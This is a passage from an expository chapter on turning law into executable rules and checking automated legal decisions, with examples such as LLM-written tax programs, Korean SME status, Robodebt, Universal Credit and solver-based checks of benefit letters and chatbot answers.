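Models have since become much better at this. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models translate US federal tax forms and their instructions into code, with one small function for each box on a form. The program has more than 10,000 lines. Having a function for each box makes errors easier to find, because a test return gives the correct value of every box as well as the final tax.

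The researchers have a model write all the functions, and the computer runs them on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program. Wherever a box has the wrong value, the model rewrites the function for that box, and the computer runs the returns again. When everything matches, the researchers freeze the program and test it on returns the model has not seen, from a collection written by accountants called TaxCalcBench.

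The table shows the share of returns for tax year 2025 that were entirely correct. In "general debugging", the model also received the results of running its program, but the system didn't direct it to particular boxes.

| Model | No program | No program, with web search | Program written in one pass | General debugging | Box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
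| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | – | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

GPT-6 was far more accurate when it wrote a program than when it worked out each return itself, and most of the gain came before any repair. The loop's contribution is less clear, because it greatly improved GPT-5.5's results, but the two Claude models and Kimi K3 did better with general debugging. For tax year 2024, however, GPT-6 scored 100% both in one pass and with the loop but 86.3% with general debugging, and GPT-5.5 scored only 35.3% with the loop. Most of GPT-5.5's errors came from one function, which calculated the refund line incorrectly and so made every return with a refund wrong.

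The columns may not be fully comparable, because they may cover different numbers of returns. All the 2025 scores for programs are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 returns, while the scores without a program are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50. This alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as GPT-6's.

A score of 100% also leaves a lot untested, because the accountants' returns run only about 73% of the program's branches. One function calculates the maximum deduction for state and local taxes. For most taxpayers the maximum is $40,000, but it falls by 30% of any income above $500,000, down to a minimum of $10,000. If no test return had income above $500,000, the function could use 3% instead of 30% and still pass.

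To look beyond the test returns, Han and colleagues picked 50 boxes at random and compared Claude Opus 5.5's functions with reference versions. An AI system proved that 43 of the functions gave the same results as their references for every possible input. For the other seven, it found inputs where the results differed. Claude's function was wrong in six of these. In the seventh, Claude's function was right and the reference was wrong, because the reference gave certain widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 when the instructions said $200,000.

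These programs encode tax forms, which is easier than encoding statutes because officials have already interpreted the law, gathered the year's changes in one place and written instructions for ordinary taxpayers. But if the officials misread the statute, a perfect encoding of the form would repeat their error. Accountants who followed the same instructions would probably repeat it in the test answers too.

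### Testing against real outcomes

Code written from a statute can be checked against company reports that were not written for testing. Korean law gives small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) advantages in tax, finance and public procurement, and listed companies state in their annual reports whether they qualify. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) compared 10,901 of these statements with the results of a program he had written from the law. The statements came from 1,677 companies for 2015 to 2023, and each covers one company in one year (a firm-year).

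A company generally counts as an SME if its average revenue over three years is below a ceiling for its industry and its assets are below 500 billion won. A company that outgrows the revenue ceiling keeps its status for a three-year grace period. In 2015, these ceilings replaced tests based on employees and capital. A transitional provision in the amending decree let companies that were SMEs under the old tests keep that status until 31 March 2018. This provision is in the notes at the end of the decree, so someone who encoded only the main text would miss it.

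Without the transitional provision, Bae's program agreed with the companies' statements in 83% to 86% of cases each year from 2015 to 2017. With it, agreement rose to between 89% and 90%. The amounts of the ceilings mattered much less. When Bae applied the higher 2025 ceilings to all the earlier years, only 3.5% of the decisions about size changed.

### Which version of the law?

Developers often handle changes in the law by giving the program the text in force on the relevant date. In Korea this isn't enough, because the new ceilings were in force in 2016 but did not apply to companies that the transitional provision protected. Another rule fixes a company's status for a year at a time using the previous year's figures, so when the ceilings rose in September 2025, companies with revenue between the old and new limits had to wait for SME status. Bae found 44 such companies, and none had switched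 in its next report.

US income tax poses a different problem because the tax authority publishes each year's inflation-adjusted amounts the previous autumn. A program that looked for the latest document on 15 December 2021 would find the amounts for 2022 and apply them to 2021 income. To measure the effect of a one-year error, Bae applied the previous year's law to 2,000 artificial tax returns. The tax changed by at least 1% on half of them. A programmer encoding point-in-time law therefore has to establish which period each provision governs as well as when it took effect.

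### One disputed sentence

The second paragraph of the Korean transitional provision says that the protected companies "shall not be deemed SMEs" under the grace-period rule. This could mean that a company can't use the grace period while it has the transitional protection but can claim three more years afterwards, or that it never gets a grace period. Bae found no court ruling or official interpretation that settles the point, and he encoded the stricter reading.

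The two readings give different results for 189 firm-years. The companies' statements match the stricter reading in 130 of them and the generous one in 59. The wording of the reports also supports the stricter reading. Six companies mentioned when their status ended, and all six dates fit that reading. Eight of the nine companies that consistently reported in line with the generous reading had repeated the same sentence word for word since 2017, which looks more like habit than a legal opinion.

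This is moderate evidence at best. An earlier version of Bae's data had errors in about 2% of the labels, and with those errors the split was nearly even, at 113 to 104. He later checked all 189 statements by hand, and a second person who did not know his answers agreed with him on nearly all the statements that both could decide. But companies can misread the law, and a court could prefer the generous reading no matter how many companies reported otherwise.

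### Grading against one's own reading

Researchers often write both the rules and the answers they use to test those rules, as Simpson and colleagues did. Bae could measure how misleading this can be because he could compare his own program with the companies' statements.

Bae asked four language models to write programs for the same Korean rules. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the provisions it needed, its programs agreed with Bae's own program 98.9% of the time but with the companies' statements only 89.0% of the time. If he had used only his own program as the answer key, he would have reported near-perfect accuracy.

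If Bae's program is wrong about a company, a model that makes the same mistake gets a point, and a model that applies the law correctly loses one. The score therefore measures how closely a model follows Bae's reading, including his errors. This also affects comparisons between methods. Giving Gemini a fuller set of provisions instead of a short fixed list improved its score by 2.1 percentage points against Bae's program, but by only 0.6 against the statements. Bae notes that some of this shrinkage is an arithmetical consequence of errors in his program.

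The 89% figure does not measure the program's true accuracy. Bae examined a sample of the disagreements and estimated that about a third involved companies that probably failed an ownership test, which his program leaves out. Roughly another quarter seemed to involve companies that had used up their grace period before his data began. The disagreements therefore reflect a mix of missing rules, missing facts and errors by the companies. The statements are also not completely independent of the program, since Bae used them to choose when the grace period starts, though this choice held up when he checked it on companies he had set aside.

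A program can match real outcomes without using the right rule. Some of Gemini's programs contained only the current law, without the transitional provision, but the input data included each company's status under the old tests. The programs used this status to give those companies the ordinary grace period. The results matched those under the transitional provision through 2017 but, under Bae's reading, differed from 2018 on. Anyone who tested only the earlier years would have seen correct answers, although the execution trace would have shown the wrong provision for each of these companies.

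### A rule that no threshold captures

When a law depends on judgment, a simple program can fail to match how it is applied. In Germany, hospitals may perform certain complex procedures only if they expect to do enough of them each year. The required number is fixed, but predicting whether a hospital will reach it takes judgment. Bae compared a simple threshold program with 7,845 decisions by health insurers for 2021 to 2024. Depending on which case counts it used, the program agreed with the insurers in 83% to 90% of cases, while a program that always answered "allowed" would have agreed in 92%.

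Most of the difficulty concerned hospitals below the threshold that had no formal exception. Insurers allowed 34% of them to continue for 2021, 64% for 2022, and around 70% in each of the next two years. Each hospital submits a forecast of its future cases, which insurers can reject only if they have "justified substantial doubts" about it. That standard was in the rules throughout, but its application changed. For 2022, hospitals could cite the pandemic to explain a low count, and later the insurers had to reject a forecast whenever they had such doubts. Bae doesn't claim that these changes caused the increase, since the number of hospitals below the threshold was also growing.

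A programmer can encode the threshold, the presumption in favour of the hospital's forecast and the steps for rejecting it. But "substantial" doubt is an open-textured term, so someone has to look at the particular hospital to decide whether it applies. If an agency left that step out, its program would refuse hospitals that the law allows to operate, even though the trace of each refusal would be complete and accurate.

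## When can a fully traceable decision still be unlawful?

A decision can be unlawful even when the program applies its rules perfectly and records every step. The agency may have added a rule that no law authorises, or a rule may implement an unlawful regulation. The program may also apply a threshold where the law requires an official's judgment, as with the German hospital forecasts.

### Robodebt

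The best-known case of an agency automating a rule without legal authority is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits since 2010. The tax office had records of each person's annual earnings, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. When the department lacked fortnightly figures, it spread the annual amount evenly across the year, a method called income averaging.

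Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other 13. Averaging the year's income of A$26,000 assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. Assume a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. This person had no income while on benefits, so A$500 was the right amount. A program that used the average would produce this trace.

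| Step | Calculation | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | A$26,000 | Tax office record |
| Income per fortnight | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 | None |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 − 50% of A$900 = A$50 | Income test |
| Debt | 13 × (A$500 − A$50) = A$5,850 | Power to recover overpayments |

The tax record is accurate and the arithmetic is correct, but the person never owed the A$5,850. A lawyer could find the mistake by checking what legal authority supports the second row. If the programmer had cited the department's own instructions there, the trace would have looked complete.

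Averaging gives the right answer for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so testing it only on such people would have found no errors. But many people on benefits have irregular earnings. An expert who wrote a report on the scheme explained in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the department's use of income averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. An annual total can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so on its own it can't prove an overpayment. The department left recipients to find old payslips and disprove the average, which put the burden of proof on them. Negation as failure does much the same when a caseworker forgets to record an exemption.

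Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface to the inquiry's 2023 report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality, according to The New Daily (2023). Tribunals had repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases while the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme was facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop basing debts on averaging alone until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme the same month.

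A second team that encoded the Act without seeing the department's design would have calculated no debt for the person in the example. Comparing the two programs would have exposed the averaging step. But probably no one would have acted on it, given how the department treated the tribunals' decisions.

The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily reports that it collected over A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a broader count of more than 500,000 victims.

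In 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation to settle a second case, the Knox class action. A year later Parliament passed a bill to exempt those payments from certain rules, according to OPAX, an independent parliamentary record (*Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Santow and Sacher (2026), of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, put the total cost to taxpayers of addressing the injustice at about A$2 billion.

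### Two paydays in one month

Robodebt's software departed from the law, but the British government lost a case two years before the Robodebt inquiry began even though the software in that case had followed the regulation exactly.

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age, including many with jobs. The Department for Work and Pensions calculates it for monthly "assessment periods", which start on the day of the month when the person first claimed. Regulation 54 bases earned income on "the actual amounts received in that period". Employers report their employees' pay to the tax authority, HMRC, and the department's computer uses those reports.

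Danielle Johnson worked in a school canteen for £472 a month. Because she had claimed on 31 August 2017, each of her assessment periods began on the last day of a month. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. In 2018, her February pay arrived on 28 February, the first day of an assessment period. Because 31 March was a Saturday and the day before was Good Friday, her March pay arrived on Thursday 29 March, in the same period. The computer counted two salaries in that period and none in the next.

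This matters because the two errors don't cancel out. A parent in her position had a work allowance of £192, the amount she could earn in each period before losing any benefit. Every pound she earned above that reduced the benefit by 63p. With a maximum award of about £950, the two patterns compare as follows.

| | One salary in each period | Two salaries, then none |
|---|---|---|
| Award for the first period | £773.60 | £476.24 |
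| Award for the second period | £773.60 | £950.00 |
| Total benefit | £1,547.20 | £1,426.24 |

Her pay is £944 either way, but the second pattern costs her £120.96, which is 63% of the allowance she could not use in the month without pay. Someone with her dates would have had four such months in 2018 and lost about £484, which is close to her own estimate of £500 a year. Someone with the same job and pay who had claimed in the middle of the month would have lost nothing.

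Johnson and three other single parents challenged the calculation. A lower court ruled in their favour, reading the words "based on" in regulation 54 flexibly enough to let the department count a salary in the month it belonged to. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020). Lady Justice Rose held that the regulation referred to the money received in the period, subject only to adjustments in the regulations themselves. One of her reasons was that the government had designed Universal Credit to be calculated automatically, whereas the lower court's reading would have required officials to work out which period every bonus, commission and late payment belonged to.

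The claimants still won, because Rose held that the government had acted irrationally by failing to add an exception for this situation. English courts rarely find irrationality, because it requires a decision that no reasonable minister could have made. Here the effect was arbitrary, predictable and harmful, and it worked against the aim of encouraging employment. One claimant, Claire Woods, turned down a promotion because receiving two of the higher salaries in one period would have left her with no benefit.

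The department argued that a large automated system needs simple rules and that changing the software would be expensive. One witness put the minimum cost at about £7.35 million, and another spoke of hundreds of millions. Rose was not persuaded, because weekends and bank holidays are known years in advance and programmers had already accommodated many other amendments. A computer could recognise two similar payments to someone whose payday fell at the end of an assessment period.

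The judgment is narrow. Lord Justice Underhill accepted that a workable system may need rules that are harsh in some cases, and he stressed that the ruling did not affect Universal Credit more generally. The court mentioned that it might affect 85,000 claimants, while the Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) estimated under 1% of people who were working and receiving the benefit.

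### The text in force was not the whole law

The government's fix, *The Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020), took effect on 16 November that year. If an employer reports two regular monthly payments in one assessment period, the department may now count one of them in a different period. The amendment does not apply to earlier periods, so it did not settle what should happen to people who had already lost money.

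One of them was a hospital records assistant who claimed Universal Credit on 28 January 2020. Her employer paid her on the last Wednesday of each month, so two salary payments fell in her first assessment period, and the department awarded her nothing. It made the same decision for three later periods. A tribunal upheld all four decisions because they followed the regulations that applied at the time.

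In *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023), the Upper Tribunal overturned the earlier decisions. Judge Wright agreed that the old text applied and that it gave the claimant nothing. But he held that, after *Johnson*, it was unlawful to use the calculation in that text for someone in her position, including in decisions the department had made before the Court of Appeal ruled.

This is a serious problem for a rule program, even one that handles point-in-time law well. On 28 February 2020, the date of the first decision, a program with the right version of every regulation would have calculated the award of nothing, with a faultless trace. Its programmers could not have included the Johnson ruling, because the court did not give it until June. Afterwards they could have programmed it to identify similar cases, but would still have had no rule for calculating the award. The Upper Tribunal left the choice of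 method to the Secretary of State and said only that he could not use the old one.

### No vehicles in the park

Regulation 54 at least gave a definite answer. Many legal provisions don't, and the philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why with the example of a rule banning vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, a toy car or a tank that serves as a war memorial. Hart distinguished a word's "core of settled meaning" from a "penumbra of doubt", where a judge has to exercise discretion. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), a proposal for AI that produces checkable legal arguments, describes this as the problem of open texture.

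A programmer can easily encode the ban:

`barred if vehicle and in the park`

For the memorial, though, someone has to enter "yes" or "no" for "vehicle" before the program can run. The trace then records that the tank was a vehicle and that the rule therefore barred it. It leaves out the reasoning that decided the case, such as whether the ban was meant to protect pedestrians or to keep the park quiet. That judgment now falls to the person who fills in the form, who may not realise that they are deciding a legal question.

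Adding a definition helps only with the cases the programmer thought of. If a vehicle is defined as something with wheels and a motor, a ban on vehicles allows a horse and cart but excludes an electric wheelchair. The programmer can add an exception for wheelchairs, but then has to decide whether to exempt mobility scooters, or an ambulance on its way to an injured child.

Heydari and Leowald reply that much of the law has little of this uncertainty. They give the examples of deadlines, tax calculations, eligibility rules and cross-references, which they say leave no room for competing interpretations once the facts are known. For these, they argue, a program can guarantee that the result follows from the encoded rules. For questions of judgment, it can check only the structure of the argument, such as whether someone weighing one right against another has considered everyone affected, and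 lawyers can still disagree about the premises.

Drawing on the philosopher John Horty, they also expect the uncertain part to shrink as courts decide more cases. Suppose a court bans mopeds from the park because their speed endangers pedestrians, and holds that this danger outweighs their recreational use. A later court must then ban a motor scooter that poses the same danger, but it can't use that reason to ban a child's tricycle, which poses no such danger. Whether the ambulance may enter remains open, because no court has yet weighed its emergency function.

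This is a good account of how precedent can make a vague rule more predictable, but someone still has to judge whether a new scooter is as dangerous as the moped, and legislators keep adding vague terms. A precise rule doesn't guarantee a lawful result either. How to calculate monthly earnings is the sort of question Heydari and Leowald regard as determinate, and the Universal Credit computer calculated them as regulation 54 required.

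### When should the program stop?

An agency can use a rule program for the clear cases and send the others to a person. For CalFresh, a program could calculate the income of someone with fixed hours and a fixed wage. If the hours varied, it could pause until a caseworker entered the income the person "reasonably anticipates", then continue with that figure. The trace should record who supplied the figure and why, because a reviewer needs to examine that judgment separately from the arithmetic.

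It is hard to choose when a program should stop and refer a case to an official. If it refers too many cases, it saves little work, and busy officials may start approving its suggestions without much thought. If it refers too few, it will decide cases where nobody noticed that judgment was needed. Catala programs stop when two exceptions conflict or when no rule supplies an amount. A payment that arrives two days early causes neither problem, so the program would not stop.

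The designers of Universal Credit had considered a trigger that could have flagged Johnson's double salary. In January 2012 a minister worried that people might arrange to receive large bonuses in some months and low pay in others. Officials told him they were working on thresholds that would prompt an investigation when earnings changed by more than a set amount. The thresholds were meant to address fraud rather than bank holidays, and the final system did not include them.

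### Laws that limit automation

Some countries limit automation by law, but the limits differ. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions only if a legal provision permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of assessment is the authority's power to make the final decision on whether a condition is met.

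That second exclusion is narrower than it looks, because a vague term doesn't automatically give the authority a margin of assessment. German courts usually decide for themselves what such a term means. The section also has little to do with the closest German equivalents of this chapter's examples, tax and social security, which have their own provisions. Those provisions allow full automation if there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case.

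Under Finland's 2023 amendments to its Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may automate a case if it has determined in advance that such cases need no individual consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the parts that need it. The computer must follow processing rules that people have drawn up beforehand from the applicable law. This excludes a language model that decides the case itself, but would allow the combined approach to CalFresh, in which a caseworker estimates the income and a program does the rest. People must normally also be able to request a correction, which an official then considers.

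In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the French Constitutional Council upheld a law that let authorities base individual decisions solely on an algorithm, but it attached conditions. The authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the program handled their case. It may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. A fixed copy of a language model does not revise itself, so it might satisfy the second condition. Few agencies using one could satisfy the first, because nobody can yet explain in detail how such a model reaches a particular answer.

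The German and French limits do not address a mistake like Robodebt. Averaging was a fixed calculation that left nothing to discretion, and an official could explain it in one sentence. Permission to use a computer would not have made the formula lawful, so someone would still have had to compare it with the Act. Finland's rule comes closer to addressing such a mistake, because it requires the processing rules to derive from the applicable law. Universal Credit's calculation would probably have passed all three tests, since regulation 54 authorised it and required no individual assessment.

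### Australia after Robodebt

Australian Acts that permit automation typically treat a computer's decision as that of a minister or the head of an agency, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), which advises officials on preparing legislation. Parliamentary committees also generally expect the Act to identify which decisions a computer may make, according to the office's earlier guidance (2025). These practices show who is responsible for a decision, but they don't establish that the computer's rules are right.

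The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted both recommendations and consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). A narrower duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies starts on 10 December 2026.

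Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would prohibit agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating, explain decisions to the people affected and let staff override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register and give the Commonwealth Ombudsman power to audit the systems.

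Kate Chaney MP's main current example is an aged-care tool that determined how much support older people received. She told Parliament that, for most of a year, staff could not change a result even when they believed it was wrong (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*). The government has since allowed staff to correct results that are "clearly incorrect". In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Chaney criticises this as a late fix that covers only aged care.

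The power to override a result would help in a case like that, where an official can see that the tool has misjudged someone's needs. It would have helped less with Robodebt, because an official who believed in averaging would have had no reason to intervene. The Ombudsman's audits might help more, but Robodebt continued even after several oversight agencies had examined it. An audit would need to test whether the formula complied with the Act, and somebody would need the power to stop the scheme if it did not.

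OPAX lists the bill as before Parliament as of 7 September, the day Kate Chaney MP introduced it. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own framework, according to a news report on her website (2026). A separate bill covered the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. In July, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that this bill would allow automation even of decisions that involve discretion and evaluative judgment. Santow and Sacher had argued in June that the NDIS bill should specify which decisions were safe to automate and provide for effective oversight and review. It passed in August, amid denials about automation, according to Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore?* (2026).

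## How can a solver check an agent's legal reasoning?

A rule program works out a decision once somebody has entered the facts in the right fields. An agent can read letters, payslips and testimony, then draft a decision with reasons. Before sending the draft, the agency can use a solver to check it against encoded law.

### Turning a benefits letter into logic

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built a check of this kind for CalFresh. It tests the explanation in the county's letter, so it works the same way whether a caseworker, a rule program or an agent wrote the letter.

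The process starts with the law. Software splits the state's Manual of Policies and Procedures (MPP) into provisions and draws a fixed vocabulary from them, with terms such as `GrossIncome` and `HouseholdSize`. A language model, OpenAI's o1, then translates each provision into a formal rule that uses only those terms. For the man in San Diego, the relevant rule is

`if GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit, then not Eligible`

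and it carries the citation MPP §63-409.111.

The same model then translates the letter's reasoning into the same vocabulary. Scripts extract the facts from the hearing decision, including his income of $2,678.41 and a limit of $2,082. The outcome becomes the statement `not Eligible`.

The solver looks for a way to make all these statements true together. Here it finds one, so the explanation passes. If the county had given the same reason but approved him, the solver would report a conflict, because the rule and the figures would make him ineligible.

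The solver would also identify the conflict by returning a small set of statements that can't all be true, called an unsatisfiable core. Leaving out any one of these statements would remove the conflict. Because each rule has a citation, the software can turn the core into a list of provisions for a caseworker or an appeal judge to read. A conflict shows only that the explanation fails, and the decision may still be right for another reason.

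### Fifty hearing decisions

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested the software on 50 Californian hearing decisions, ten for each of five grounds of eligibility. They chose cases that depended on a single provision. For each case, they made a second version with the same explanation but the opposite outcome, for a total of 100 tests. The software was supposed to accept the originals and reject the reversed versions. It gave the correct verdict about 98% of the time.

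| Ground | Correct verdicts | Score for naming the provision |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 100% | 0.83 |
| Residency | 100% | 0.79 |
| Resources | 100% | 0.72 |
| Student status | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 0.51 |

The last column gives the F1 score for the reversed versions only. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the software misses the right provision or adds wrong ones. The researchers report that the cores consistently included the right provision. If they always did, the score of 0.51 for income cases would mean that about two in three of the provisions named in those cases were wrong.

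Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla think the low scores reflect rules that depend more on context. Duplicate rules may be another cause. Their paper prints the gross-income rule twice, citing §63-409.111 in one place and §63-301.1 in another. If the software holds both copies, either one alone can produce the conflict, and the solver may return the wrong citation. The researchers acknowledge that one conflict can have several minimal cores, so an appeal judge should treat the list as a starting point.

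The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because reversed outcomes are easy to spot. Even someone who knew nothing about CalFresh would notice the mistake in a letter that read "your income is too high, so we have approved your claim". The software hardly needs the law to catch it either, because the translated explanation already includes the claim that income above the limit rules a person out, which contradicts an approval.

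When a county makes a real mistake, the letter's reason and outcome usually agree with each other, but the county has misapplied the law. It might have used last year's limit, counted income that the rules exclude, or overlooked an exemption. The study included no known mistakes of this kind, so it doesn't show how many the software would catch.

### Denied because she owns a bicycle

Suppose a woman who lives alone on $1,200 a month applies for CalFresh, and an agent drafts a letter refusing her because she owns a bicycle. No CalFresh rule mentions bicycles, so the refusal doesn't contradict any rule, and the solver accepts it.

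Let *L* stand for the encoded law, *F* for the facts and *D* for the decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's software runs a consistency test, which asks whether all three can be true together:

`L and F and D is satisfiable`

An entailment test is stricter. It asks whether the law and the facts force the decision, written `L and F ⊨ D`. A solver can establish this by assuming the opposite decision and looking for a contradiction:

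`L and F and not D is unsatisfiable`

With the gross-income rule as the law, the two refusals compare as follows.

| | Man refused for his income | Woman refused for her bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Can law, facts and refusal all be true? | Yes | Yes |
| Can law, facts and approval all be true? | No | Yes |
| Consistency test | Passes | Passes |
| Entailment test | Passes | Fails |

The rules on income and residence that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla print both end in "not eligible". If every rule has that form, the solver can satisfy them all by marking the applicant ineligible, whatever the facts are. It would then never find that a refusal conflicted with the law, though it could still find a conflict with the record, for instance if the letter misstated somebody's income. A check built this way would protect the state against unlawful approvals but do little for people whom the county wrongly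 refused.

### What an entailment test needs

Rules that only disqualify people can't prove that anyone is eligible, so an entailment test based on them would reject every approval. Somebody has to add a rule that a person is eligible if no ground for refusal applies. The law and the facts then make the woman eligible, and even the consistency test would reject the decision to refuse her. As with Kowalski's "only if" definitions, the list of grounds has to be complete.

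The law and the facts also have to be consistent with each other, because in ordinary logic a contradiction entails everything. One of the Californian rules shows how easily an encoder can get this wrong. The manual requires a student to meet at least one exemption in order to be eligible. The printed encoding is

`if IsStudent, then HasStudentExemption`

with no mention of eligibility. For a student without an exemption, this rule contradicts the facts before anyone has decided anything. The consistency test would therefore reject a correct refusal, and an entailment test would "prove" both the refusal and an approval. Student status was the only ground on which the software gave wrong verdicts, possibly for this reason.

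A bad explanation can pass even a sound entailment test. If the man in San Diego had received the letter about the bicycle, the law and the facts would still have entailed his refusal, because of his income. To test the stated reason, the solver should receive only the facts and provisions that the letter relies on. It must not assume the letter's own rule ("people with bicycles are ineligible"), since the refusal would then follow automatically. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla retrieve the provisions an explanation cites, but they also give the solver the explanation's rule.

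*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026), on Taiwanese financial law, describes a system that runs an entailment test. The solver receives the law, the facts and the statement that no penalty applies, and a contradiction confirms the violation. If there is no contradiction, the system treats the encoding as faulty and rewrites it until one appears. That may be a sensible way to debug rules on a case where the regulator has already found a violation, but on a new case the system could rewrite the encoded law until it wrongly showed that an innocent company had broken it.

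The program in *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) handles unsupported conclusions better. It applies European rules on police data. If no rule settles the question, it returns "indecisive" and prompts the user for the facts most likely to help. If the rules clash, it returns "contradictory" and logs the conflict for an expert.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

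Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a norm check that runs both tests. A customer uploads a policy, such as an airline's refund terms, and a language model encodes it. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, other models split the answer into premises and a conclusion, and a solver compares these with the encoded policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, first released in November 2025) defines the main findings as follows, where *C* is the conclusion.

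| Finding | Test | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | `L and F` is unsatisfiable | The premises contradict the policy |
| Invalid | `L and F ⊨ not C` | The policy rules the conclusion out |
| Valid | `L and F ⊨ C` | The policy forces the conclusion |
| Satisfiable | Neither `C` nor `not C` follows | The conclusion is possible but unsupported |

If the rules only disqualified people, the software would label the refusal over the bicycle "satisfiable". It checks for "impossible" first, so it doesn't label a conclusion "valid" just because the premises contradict each other.

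The paper's example is a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and everyone pays 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can get in, and a chatbot tells her that she can't. That is true if she pays without using park credit, because she owes $35.75. But the park sells credit at 60 cents on the dollar. If she uses it, her discount drops to 25%, and the price before tax rises to $38.13. She can cover $15 of that with credit that costs her $9, so her total with tax is $35.34, and she can get in. The solver found both scenarios and marked the chatbot's answer "satisfiable". Two Claude models from 2025 accepted it as valid.

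The solver also exposes errors in the policy's encoding. Ryanair's refund policy denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later grants them to passengers the airline refused to board. The model encoded these as two unconditional rules. When a passenger denied boarding asked for a refund, the solver reported "impossible" and returned both rules. Catala's built-in exceptions avoid this kind of clash.

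### How often it approves a correct answer

AWS's launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the technical paper, An and colleagues ran the check three times on each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents, using encodings that nobody had corrected by hand. The check approved correct answers in only 169 of 1,131 decisions, or 14.9%. It also approved 10 wrong answers.

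The paper's main result is a "soundness" of 99.4%, the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrongful approvals. A check that never approved anything would score 100%. Someone who has just received an approval would care more about the error rate among approvals, which was 10 out of 179, or about 1 in 18.

An and colleagues also had three language models judge the same answers without a solver, and counted an answer as approved only if all three agreed. The models approved 366 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. The solver approved a third as many wrong answers, but mostly because it approved far fewer answers overall. Its approvals were right 94.4% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the models.

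The researchers reply that the chatbot can still revise an unapproved answer or pass it to an employee. On real company policies, three rounds of revision with the solver's feedback raised the share of answers the check approved from 9% to 46%. After people spent several hours correcting the encoding of Ryanair's terms, the check approved 45.5% of correct answers instead of 25%, and the number of wrong answers it approved fell from two to none. That test had only 62 questions, and the people correcting the encoding had seen some of them.

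This trade-off may suit a company whose chatbot could promise a refund by mistake. It suits a welfare office less well, because a wrongful delay can leave someone without food. If the check approved only 15% of correct decisions, caseworkers would still have to review most cases.

### Prosecutor, defence and solver

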